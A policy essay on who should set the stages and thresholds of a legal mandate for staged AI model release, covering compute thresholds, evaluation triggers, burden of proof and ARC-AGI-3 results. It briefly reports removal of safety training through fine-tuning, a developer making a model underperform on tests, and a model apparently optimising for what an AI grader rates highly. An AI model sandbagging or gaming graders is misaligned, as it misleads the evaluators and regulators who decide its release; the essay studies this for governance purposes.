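# Who should set the stages and thresholds in a legal mandate for staged AI model release

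## What a stage boundary is and who could set it

Staged release means giving people access to a new AI model in steps, each open to more users or allowing more uses than the last. A developer might begin with its own staff, move on to a few chosen customers, and then open the model to the paying public. Companies do this by choice. If the law required it, somebody would have to define the steps, choose the measurement used to decide when a model moves from one to the next, and change both as models improve. Four kinds of body could do this: a legislature, a regulator, the developers themselves, or a standards body. A standards body is an organisation, usually private and run by experts, that writes technical standards to which laws may refer.

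### The usual order of access

A stage is one step in a release, defined by who may use the model and how. Most releases begin with internal use, when only the developer's employees can run the model. Access then widens to selected partners, meaning outside testers, security researchers or a few customers whom the developer picks by name. Public access follows, through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The model stays on servers that the developer controls. Fine-tuning access also lets customers train the model on their own data, still on those servers. In the last stage, open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download and alter them.

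Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and noted that no standards body existed to define responsible release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguished models published with their weights, source code, training data and documentation from the many published as weights alone, though people call both "open source". A statute that used the phrase to name a stage would have to specify whether weights alone counted.

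The order follows from what a developer can still do after each step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the options of a company that hosts its own model: it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies that people have downloaded. Fine-tuning access falls in between. The paper cites one research team that removed the safety training from a closed model through the provider's own fine-tuning service, where the provider can at least detect and stop such attempts. Another team removed the safety training from Meta's downloadable Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, which a provider cannot detect or stop on downloaded copies. A regulator can therefore learn little from a good test result for the hosted model about the versions that strangers will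 make from its weights.

Access also leaks during early stages. Solaiman points out that approved users can share their screens or passwords, or pass on the weights. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a period before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days into it.

A lawmaker could also reverse this order. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) discusses US proposals that would require three to nine months of public deployment before a company could use a model in its own research. Lorica, who admits to a general caution about new regulation, doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. A stage can also expand what the model may do while the audience stays the same. Toh and Jain grade autonomy on five levels, from a system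 that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources and launch further agents. A law could open those levels one at a time to the same customers.

The best-known origin of staged release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own account, lists the risks that worried it, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It could have changed the next step in response to research partners' findings or signs of misuse, but it reported minimal evidence of misuse. Others had released larger models by November,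 but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete test case. In MIT Technology Review, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment", while Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI chose the stages, the evidence and the dates, and no outside body could overrule it.

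### Five decisions inside one boundary

A stage boundary is the rule that determines when a model may, or must, move from one stage to another. It looks like a single decision, but whoever writes one has to settle five things:

- what each stage permits, and to whom;
- which trigger to use, the trigger being the quantity or finding on which the boundary depends, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), the result of an evaluation (a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves), or the passage of time;
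- where the threshold lies, that is, the value of the trigger at which a legal consequence follows;
- who does the measuring;
- who may revise any of this later, and by what procedure.

Different bodies can make different decisions about a stage boundary. Suppose a statute lets a developer publish a model's weights only after 90 days of public access through an interface, and only if a licensed laboratory finds that novices using the model complete no more than 20 per cent of an approved biology test. The national standards body approves the test, and the regulator may change the percentage on 30 days' notice.

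| Decision | In the invented rule | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What each stage permits | Interface access first, open weights later | Legislature |
| Trigger | Days of public access; score on the biology test | Legislature picks the kind of trigger; standards body approves the test |
| Threshold | 90 days; 20 per cent | Legislature, at the start |
| Measurement | The novices' score | Licensed laboratory |
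| Revision | The percentage, on 30 days' notice | Regulator; the 90 days need a new statute |

The division is less clear-cut than in the table. If the standards body approves a harder test, the same 20 per cent threshold will let more capable models through. The laboratory also has influence, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers work to draw out its abilities by prompting it, giving it tools or training it a little further. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls this work elicitation and notes that it can raise measured capability significantly. If "the developer" replaced "a licensed laboratory" in the rule, the numbers would stay the same, but a company that wants to publish its model would decide how thoroughly to test it for abilities that could block publication.

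In a flow chart in *AI Regulation*, Avin divides the work further. A national regulator, with expert advice, sets the thresholds for categories of risk and revises them regularly. Outside auditors assess the model. The developer designs the means of access and rolls the model out gradually, watching for misuse, during an exclusivity period of some years. A competition authority and a central risk body agree how long that period lasts. After another audit, the model either becomes open source or, if the auditors find it dangerous, passes to a national body or an international consortium. Avin borrowed the exclusivity period from drug patents, which give way to generics, and listed the agreement between the two authorities as not yet started, so no one has tried the scheme. Its most useful feature is the competition authority, because a rule that keeps a model at the interface stage for longer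 also keeps rivals from building on its weights for longer, so the length of a stage affects market power as well as safety.

Even the choice of partners for an early stage is debatable. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral third party, a "staged release board", decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing their access after an unflattering finding.

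### What each candidate brings

A legislature can bind every company at once, and it has the best claim to decide on the public's behalf how much risk is worth taking in exchange for access. A regulator also serves the public. It has permanent staff, can demand information that companies would rather keep private, and can usually change a threshold faster than a legislature can amend an act. Developers know their own models best, including which elicitation methods work on them. A standards body can combine the expertise of many companies and researchers into one test that everyone uses, across borders if necessary.

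Schuett and colleagues propose choosing among such bodies by asking how much expertise and information each one has, how often the requirement must change and how burdensome each change is, how well the body's incentives fit the aim of the regulation, and whether someone above it can oversee it. The answers conflict for stage boundaries. Developers know the most, but their incentives fit the aim less well because they earn money by releasing models. Industry can dominate standards bodies despite their apparent neutrality, and reaching consensus among many parties can be slow. In the EU, a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law, and regulators can partly solve the oversight problem by reserving the power to decide which standards carry that presumption.

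Toh and Jain favor an independent body. They think developers who assign their own models to access tiers act fast but without independent verification, while thresholds that regulators fix in statute are authoritative "but slow and coarse". They want national AI safety institutes to administer the tiers and an international standards body to do for AI access what the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. The comparison makes the proposal look a little easier than it is. Engineers adopt internet protocols because their networks would not connect otherwise, whereas a company gains no technical benefit from accepting a tier that delays its sales, so the standards body would need legal backing.

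### Coverage thresholds do a different job

Most thresholds in AI law are coverage thresholds, which determine whether the law applies at all. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, imposed reporting duties above 10^26. Neither threshold governs a model's move from selected partners to the public, or from an interface to open weights. Schuett and colleagues describe such numbers as an initial filter, because compute is only a proxy for capability and capability is only a proxy for risk. Developers above the threshold must assess their models, and the results determine their other obligations.

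A figure of 10^26 operations would be a coverage threshold if a law exempted every model below it from its requirements, and a stage boundary if the law forbade open weights above it. A coverage threshold set too low burdens companies that pose little danger with paperwork, but a later amendment can lift that burden. If a stage boundary lets a dangerous model's weights out too early, amending the law can't undo the release.

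No law in force appears to prescribe a sequence of release stages for AI models in general, though the evidence for this is partial. In September 2026, Toh and Jain reviewed the EU's threshold, the rescinded US order and the safety frameworks of three leading developers (the companies' own written policies linking capability levels to safeguards and release decisions). They found that all of these specify what developers must do as capability rises but little about who may then have the capability. Their review was short, covering prominent examples and leaving out most jurisdictions. In November, Lorica still treated US proposals on how laboratories release models as ideas that "may struggle to become law". The staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 resulted from a case-by-case government review, without a standing list of stages.

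Coverage thresholds are the closest working precedent for stage boundaries, though an indirect one. They are most informative about revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study requested by the state's governor, advises lawmakers to provide ways to update a threshold's value and to replace its metric when it stops tracking what they care about. This advice applies at least as strongly to stage boundaries, because the trigger is likely to be a test that becomes outdated as models improve.

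### Precise rules and broad principles

Whoever sets a boundary must also choose how precise to make it. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For AI release, "publish no weights if novices score above 20 per cent" is a rule, and "release a model no more widely than its risks justify" is a principle. The legal scholar Kaplow (1992) gave the economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards*, where "standard" means a principle of this kind, not a technical document written by a standards body. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a court or an agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges someone's conduct. Rules cost more to create, but standards cost more for people to interpret when deciding how to act and for officials to apply. People are more likely to comply with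 a rule when they can cheaply work out what it requires.

Cost alone gives little reason to write detailed rules for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Few companies build them, so the cost of drafting is spread over a small number of releases, and the rules may be out of date before many models are released. Irreversibility is a reason in favour of detailed rules, because a later judgment can punish a company for publishing weights but cannot undo the publication. Somebody therefore has to decide on that boundary beforehand, either by writing a precise rule or by applying a broad principle to each model before its release. Schuett and colleagues mention two ways to do the latter, licences and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

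The choice of precision also affects who decides. A policymaker who writes a rule settles its content in advance, whereas a principle is first interpreted by the developer, who therefore holds most of the five decisions until a regulator objects. Schuett and colleagues accept that role for developers for now. Of the nine safety practices they examined, the closest to a stage boundary is the policy by which a company ties safeguards, or a pause, to levels of capability. They would keep any legal requirement to have such a policy abstract, because the risks are poorly understood and changing, attempts to set capability thresholds are new, testing has no settled best practice, and experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities. They add that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lack the expertise to write the details. They recommend starting with principles, having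 regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers apply them, building up public expertise quickly, and adding rules as practice settles. They would make reporting duties specific from the start, because governments already know what information they want and companies have reasons to withhold it.

Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They concede that this could support either principles or rules, because companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule, and they cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests as an example. Biosafety levels are a more encouraging example of precise rules. US health agencies sort biological agents into levels and specify the containment measures a laboratory must take at each, down to where the sinks go. Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its own framework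 on them. But the people who wrote the biosafety rules knew how their hazards behaved. The case for leaving AI release to principles rests largely on the claim that officials in 2024 did not know this about AI, and that case weakens with each year that governments test models themselves.

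## Training compute as the trigger

Lawmakers who wanted a precise rule for frontier models have often chosen training compute as the trigger. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the rescinded US threshold of 10^26 were set to determine which models the rules cover, so experience with them is only indirect evidence about release stages. It does show how a fixed threshold works once models start to exceed it.

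### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters over and over as a computer runs it through a large body of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Four quantities multiplied together give the total:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the EU threshold and about half the US one. The same chips would pass 10^25 on the seventeenth day and need about 165 days to reach 10^26.

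Developers can also calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, as they do when estimating it before a run starts. When Heim and Koessler made the case for this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), there was no standard way to calculate it. They recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and thought the exact details unimportant because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is fair for most models, but the details matter near a threshold. If a rule counted what the 20,000 chips could have done at peak speed, the total would be 1.6 × 10^26, putting the model on the other side of the US figure. The rule therefore needs a fixed counting method, which a technical body is better placed to set than a legislature.

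### Why lawmakers like it

Once the convention for counting compute is fixed, two people who count properly will get about the same answer. A developer can dispute whether its model gives meaningful help to a novice biologist, but it has little room to argue that it used 5 × 10^24 operations rather than 5 × 10^25. The figure is also available early. This matters because, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. A rule based on compute lets a government ask for safeguards, such as protection against theft of the weights, before the model is finished.

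Outsiders can also check the count if they have the right records. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out computing power can see how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Estimates based only on public information are much less accurate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates some undisclosed totals from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an outside estimate is 5 × 10^25, the true total could therefore be above 10^26, so a regulator would need the power to demand the developer's own count.

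Using more compute also costs more money, so a compute threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate test of company size. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and earlier experiments. This protection weakens as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for the same run would cost a little over $30 million by 2026.

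Compute is a convenient trigger but an inaccurate one, and Heim and Koessler themselves call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, explains that regulators accept such proxies because they are easier to administer and explain, and because companies can predict what will be required of them.

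### The same number at every stage

Training normally ends before release begins, so a model that took 5.4 × 10^25 operations to train has the same total whether it is available to employees, selected partners or the public, or as published weights. A rule can therefore use compute to set the stage at which a model starts. For example, it might require models trained with more than 10^26 operations to start with selected partners and allow smaller ones to go straight to the public.

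Training compute can't show when a model is ready for the next stage, because nothing that happens during a stage changes the total. The total would be the same whether testers found that the model writes working cyberattacks or six months of use turned up nothing alarming. Further training between stages would raise it, but a compute rule treats a higher total as a reason for more caution, so a developer could never qualify for a wider release by this measure.

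Under Belfield's proposal, companies would notify the government before a training run above a compute threshold, and regulators would later decide at a "release gate" whether to authorise deployment, based on independent tests. Heim and Koessler similarly propose that compute should trigger notification, testing and some precautionary safeguards, and that the developer may drop those safeguards if the tests show they are unnecessary. A restricted starting stage is a precaution of this kind. Models above the compute threshold would start there and could leave once there was evidence that the restrictions were unnecessary.

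Their reasoning also limits how severe the starting stage can be. They argue that a crude proxy should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome or definitive ones need better evidence. A few weeks of release to selected partners would meet that standard, but a permanent ban on publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would not. Publication can't be undone, which is a reason to withhold the weights of large models until someone has tested them, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban based on compute alone.

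Compute could still influence these decisions if the statute set no numerical threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk even under existing law, without a formal threshold.

### How fast a threshold ages

Suppose a legislature places a threshold above every existing model, at h times the compute of the largest one. Call h the headroom. If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, it will have grown by g^t after t years, and it reaches the threshold when g^t equals h. Taking logarithms gives:

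t = ln h / ln g

With fivefold headroom and growth of 4.5 times a year, t is 1.61 divided by 1.50, or about 1.1 years. Epoch AI's estimate, updated in November 2026, is that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, which makes t exactly one year. Across its 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times a year, the threshold would last between 0.9 and 1.2 years. At growth of 5 times a year, each doubling of the threshold adds only about five months, so tenfold headroom lasts 1.4 years and hundredfold headroom 2.9.

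The US threshold provides a rough check of the formula. When the executive order set it in October 2023, the largest public model was probably GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold was just under five times that, so the formula predicts that a model would pass it in a little less than a year. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, about 16 months after the order. The formula assumes smooth growth, but companies release large models in jumps, so an error of several months is unsurprising. The largest known run since then, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the EU threshold and five times the US one.

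Growth in training compute could slow because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has been increasing by about 1.4 times a year and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit the trend reaches around 2027. If developers did not compensate, for example by using more chips, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and a threshold set at five times the frontier would last 1.3 years instead of one. Either way, a threshold set just above the frontier would stay useful for one to two years.

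### How many models are above the thresholds

Once the largest model has passed a threshold, others follow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will do so. They projected that the world's AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute accounted for about nine-tenths of that training compute. The table gives their median forecast of the cumulative number of models, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets.

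| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and its intervals contained every observed count. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the test. A separate projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is close to theirs. It puts the number of models above 10^26 at about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and at more than 200 by 2030.

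Nobody appears to have published a complete count of actual models for 2026. Epoch AI's list names 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but its newest entries date from about the middle of 2025. It names 22 more that it thinks fell short but cannot rule out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels the second estimate speculative. Adding Grok 4 makes three. The true number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher, since leading developers seldom disclose their totals. The forecasts and the list also share a source, Epoch AI's database of notable models, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as a manual selection and not a census. Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be too low for that reason.

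On the median forecast, a rule that started every model above 10^25 FLOP in a restricted stage would have covered 32 new models during 2026 and would cover 48 during 2028. Someone would have to examine the evidence on each model before it could move to the next stage. If the regulator couldn't keep up, harmless models would be delayed along with dangerous ones.

### Which way to move it

Whether a government should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on the threshold's purpose. Belfield describes the 10^26 figure as "intended to rise over time" so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. A government with that aim should raise the threshold about as fast as the compute used to train the largest models grows. If the aim is instead to cover any model capable of a particular harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall, because researchers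 keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

The thresholds needed for the two aims diverge quickly. If both start at 10^26 operations and, for illustration, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after two years the dangerous ability takes only 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with it would by then be 2.5 × 10^27, a hundred times higher. Every model trained with an amount of compute between those figures would fall outside the first aim but within the second.

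Heim and Koessler think a danger threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve. Society may adapt, for example by patching software or screening DNA orders, so that the same ability poses less risk than before. Evidence that models above the threshold are harmless would also be a reason to raise it. A practical drawback of lowering it is that more and smaller organisations come within its scope each year, which raises costs for them and for the regulator. Cheaper chips widen the scope too, but they don't change the risk from a model trained with a given amount of compute. The EU's law requires the European Commission to update its threshold for both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding.

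A law can also set the threshold relative to the largest model trained so far, so that it needs no revision. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could staff for, although the interval runs from 6 to 35. But when a competitor trains a much larger model, an existing model drops out of scope and its release restrictions lapse, even though it has not changed and nobody has learned that it is safe. That may be acceptable for a short period of limited access meant to give defenders a head start with the newest abilities. The rule would be a poor basis for decisions about publishing weights, where the concern is what the model can do rather than how it ranks among its rivals.

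A single staging law might therefore need a rising threshold for its early stages and a falling one before the release of open weights. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to state the outcome they want and design the threshold to suit it. A legislature should choose that outcome, because the choice is a judgement about acceptable risk. A regulator given only a number would not know whether to raise or lower it.

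### Compute that the total leaves out

The thresholds come from a period when nearly all of a model's compute went into pre-training, the long first run over a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, teaching it to follow instructions or use tools, and these later steps can add a lot of capability with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically under 1 per cent of the pre-training total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. The example model with 5.4 × 10^25 operations could then perform like one pre-trained with between 2.7 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27, well past the US threshold, while its official total barely rose.

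Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the known relationship between compute and performance rests on pre-training, that later steps add little to the total, and that outside companies fine-tune the same model many times, so a new count for each version would be unworkable. The explanatory text of the EU's law, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The claim that later steps add little has become less accurate. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were using pre-training compute as their example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning, a later form of training that rewards a model for good results, had grown in importance, as had the compute spent when people use the model.

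That second kind, often called inference compute, is harder to fit into a threshold. A model can use it to reason at length before answering, or to try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough inference compute could raise a model below a threshold to the level of those above it. The effect has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might make poor use of 100,000 times its usual compute. Adding inference to the total doesn't solve the problem, because the total would then depend partly on how the model was used, and the same model might be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another.

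That dependence on use could be an advantage for release stages. The company hosting a model controls how much compute each request receives, so a law could let the public use the model with a small allowance per request while selected partners test it with a much larger one. This stops working once the weights are published, because anyone with enough chips can then use as much compute as they like. Someone would also have to measure use, which is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute capacity.

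Distillation is a third gap in a compute threshold. A developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Even if the rule counts the compute used to generate those outputs, it leaves out the much larger amount used to train the large model. The large model might therefore go first to selected partners while the distilled one goes straight to the public.

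### Hooker's objection and the reply

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, a computer scientist, found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but they are much less reliable for predicting when a specific ability will appear. Small models were also catching up. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years.

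The leaderboard evidence applies only indirectly to compute thresholds, because the leaderboard sorts models by parameters while the laws count training operations. A small model trained for a long time on a great deal of data can use a lot of compute. The evidence does support the broader point that better data and methods can substitute for scale.

Critics also fault how the rules were drafted. Some models have many specialised parts and use only a few for each request, and the rules didn't say whether to count them all. Nor did they address models that one company trains and another continues to train, or products that chain several models together. The US order had a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological data, and Hooker observed that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half the total. A compute threshold also treats two models with the same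 total training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training.

Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism misjudges what the thresholds are for. They see compute only as an initial filter for picking out the few models worth examining, and they would leave the choice of safeguards to closer study. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. US environmental officials do a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU's rules for online platforms impose extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler argue that other measures are worse first filters because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and a company can make a model underperform on a test while keeping the ability. Using less compute, however, generally does produce a weaker model.

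Hooker would replace the fixed number with an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks a government worries about, and would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year. The EU already uses a relative threshold for the risk of poverty, set at 60 per cent of median income. The index would be a better guide to risk, but it would lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that developers can tell before training whether a model will be covered. Under the index, that would depend on test results and on what everyone else released.

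The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both reject compute as the sole measure of risk and both want thresholds that can move. Events since 2024 have weakened parts of each case. Hooker objected that the thresholds caught almost no model then in use, but the EU's now catches dozens. Heim and Koessler expected pre-training to remain critical for the foreseeable future, but within two years much of the progress was coming from elsewhere. Their defence of compute as a filter still holds if the models it misses can be caught another way, for instance through a power for the regulator to extend the mandate to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. Without such a power, a developer could release a distilled model with modest total compute directly as open weights, and no one outside the company would have had reason to test it first.

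## Evaluation results as the trigger

A test can catch a small but capable model that a compute threshold misses. Test results can also change during a stage, such as when the developer adds a safeguard or testers find a better way to prompt the model, so they can help show when a model is ready for the next stage. Toh and Jain would therefore use training compute only to set a minimum level of restriction, and tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models go into the most restricted tier.

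Evaluation results are difficult to use as a trigger because scores depend heavily on the people who design the test. Somebody has to name the harm, choose the tasks, decide what tools and effort the model gets, score the answers, allow for chance, set the cutoff, and say who must prove the case when the result is close. Any of these choices can move a model from one stage to another.

### From a harm to a score

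Suppose a legislature wants to limit a model to selected partners for as long as it could help an unskilled attacker break into a company's network. The legislature should name the harm itself, and its wording affects the test result. If the statute refers to helping an unskilled attacker, testers have to recruit unskilled people and see what they can do with the model. If it refers to break-ins that the model carries out alone, testers don't need human participants. A model might do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

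A legislature will probably name several harms. Toh and Jain suggest testing for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, for persuasion, and for a model's ability to copy itself. They would place a model in the strictest tier that any one of their criteria indicates. If a law treated test results the same way, each added test would make wider release harder. For example, if each of six independent tests had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. An agency that can add tests therefore has considerable power over release, even if it can't change the cutoffs.

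The next step is to choose the tasks, which requires specialists. Nobody can test a model against every company's network, so the specialists build a sample of, say, 50 simulated networks. The model will score higher if the networks run old, unpatched software and lower if they take a week of patient work to break into. A developer that chose the tasks could select, from hundreds of reasonable ones, the 50 on which its model does worst. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to define the measurements and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. They observe that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that relies on non-public information.

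Testers then connect the model to the tasks through a harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. They decide whether it may run code or search the web, how long it may reason, and how many times it may try. The number of tries alone can determine whether the model advances. A model with a 20 per cent chance of breaking into each network per attempt will score about 20 per cent if it gets one attempt at each. With five independent attempts at each, it will break into about 67 per cent of them (1 − 0.8^5). If the cutoff is 60 per cent, the model would advance under the one-attempt test but be held back under the five-attempt test. An attacker can usually try more than once, so the five-attempt test better reflects the danger.

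The regulator can settle much of this by requiring testers to run the model with the tools and limits that users would have at the next stage. If the next stage is a public app with a code tool and a limit on reasoning time, the test should include both. If the next stage is open weights, testers have to allow for any tool that someone could attach. A technical body can update the list of tools, because the principle stays the same when the tools change.

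A break-in is simple to score because it either works or doesn't, but a written plan for growing a pathogen needs a judge. Testers may use another AI model as the judge to save money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. An AI grader could then mistake a polished but useless plan for a dangerous one. Expert graders cost more and disagree, so whoever runs the test has to specify how many experts must agree.

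### When the score is close to the cutoff

Suppose the model solves 28 of the 50 tasks, a score of 56 per cent, and the law lets models advance if their success rate is below 60 per cent. The model seems to qualify. But another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score, and the usual formula for that uncertainty is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.56 × 0.44/50) ≈ 0.07

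Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the model's true success rate on tasks like these plausibly lies between 42 and 70 per cent. The cutoff is inside that range, so the test can't establish which side of it the model falls on, and the law has to specify what happens in that case.

| Rule for advancing | Most tasks a model may solve, out of 50 | Model that solved 28 |
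|---|---|---|
| Developer must show that the true rate is below 60% | 23 | Stays with selected partners |
| Score itself must be below 60% | 29 | Advances |
| Model advances unless the regulator shows that the true rate is above 60% | 36 | Advances |

For any of the 13 scores from 24 to 36, the stage depends on who bears the burden of proof. A model near the cutoff is most likely to score in this range. The legislature should assign the burden, because doing so means choosing whether to risk holding back a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one. Toh and Jain put the burden on the developer. Under their scheme, a system that has not yet been shown to be safe gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or goes provisionally into the next tier up until the evidence arrives.

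The burden of proof also determines who has a reason to pay for a better test. A developer that has to prove its case with 50 tasks will want more. If the model kept scoring 56 per cent, the test would need about 590 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 60. If the regulator had the burden instead, it would have to pay for the extra tasks, and the developer would gain from a short, noisy test.

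The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the 50 tasks are independent. If ten of the simulated networks share one flaw, testers learn little more from them than from one network, and the true uncertainty is larger. The interval also does not measure whether the tasks resemble real networks. The specialists who chose the tasks have to judge that, and adding more tasks of the same kind will not settle it.

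No statistical method can determine the 60 per cent figure either. It should represent something, such as the point at which security experts think criminals would find the model worth using. Developers already choose such figures and descriptions when they write capability levels into their safety frameworks. A legislature could state the aim in words and leave the regulator to find the number, but it would then need to prevent the regulator from changing the number in a way that changes the aim.

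### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much testing conditions matter. It is a set of unfamiliar games, built and run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, that an AI model must work out without instructions. The evidence it offers for stage boundaries is indirect, because the games involve no dangerous knowledge and the published scores rank models without determining who can access them. But the test is recent, and both ARC Prize and the models' developers have published a lot of detail about it.

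When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every frontier model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1 per cent. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports that those two newer models still scored below half a per cent. ARC Prize's results table lists 7.78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A lawmaker who set a 60 per cent cutoff in March would have thought it remote, but a model passed it in early September. By November, the test also no longer distinguished between the strongest models, as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 per cent.

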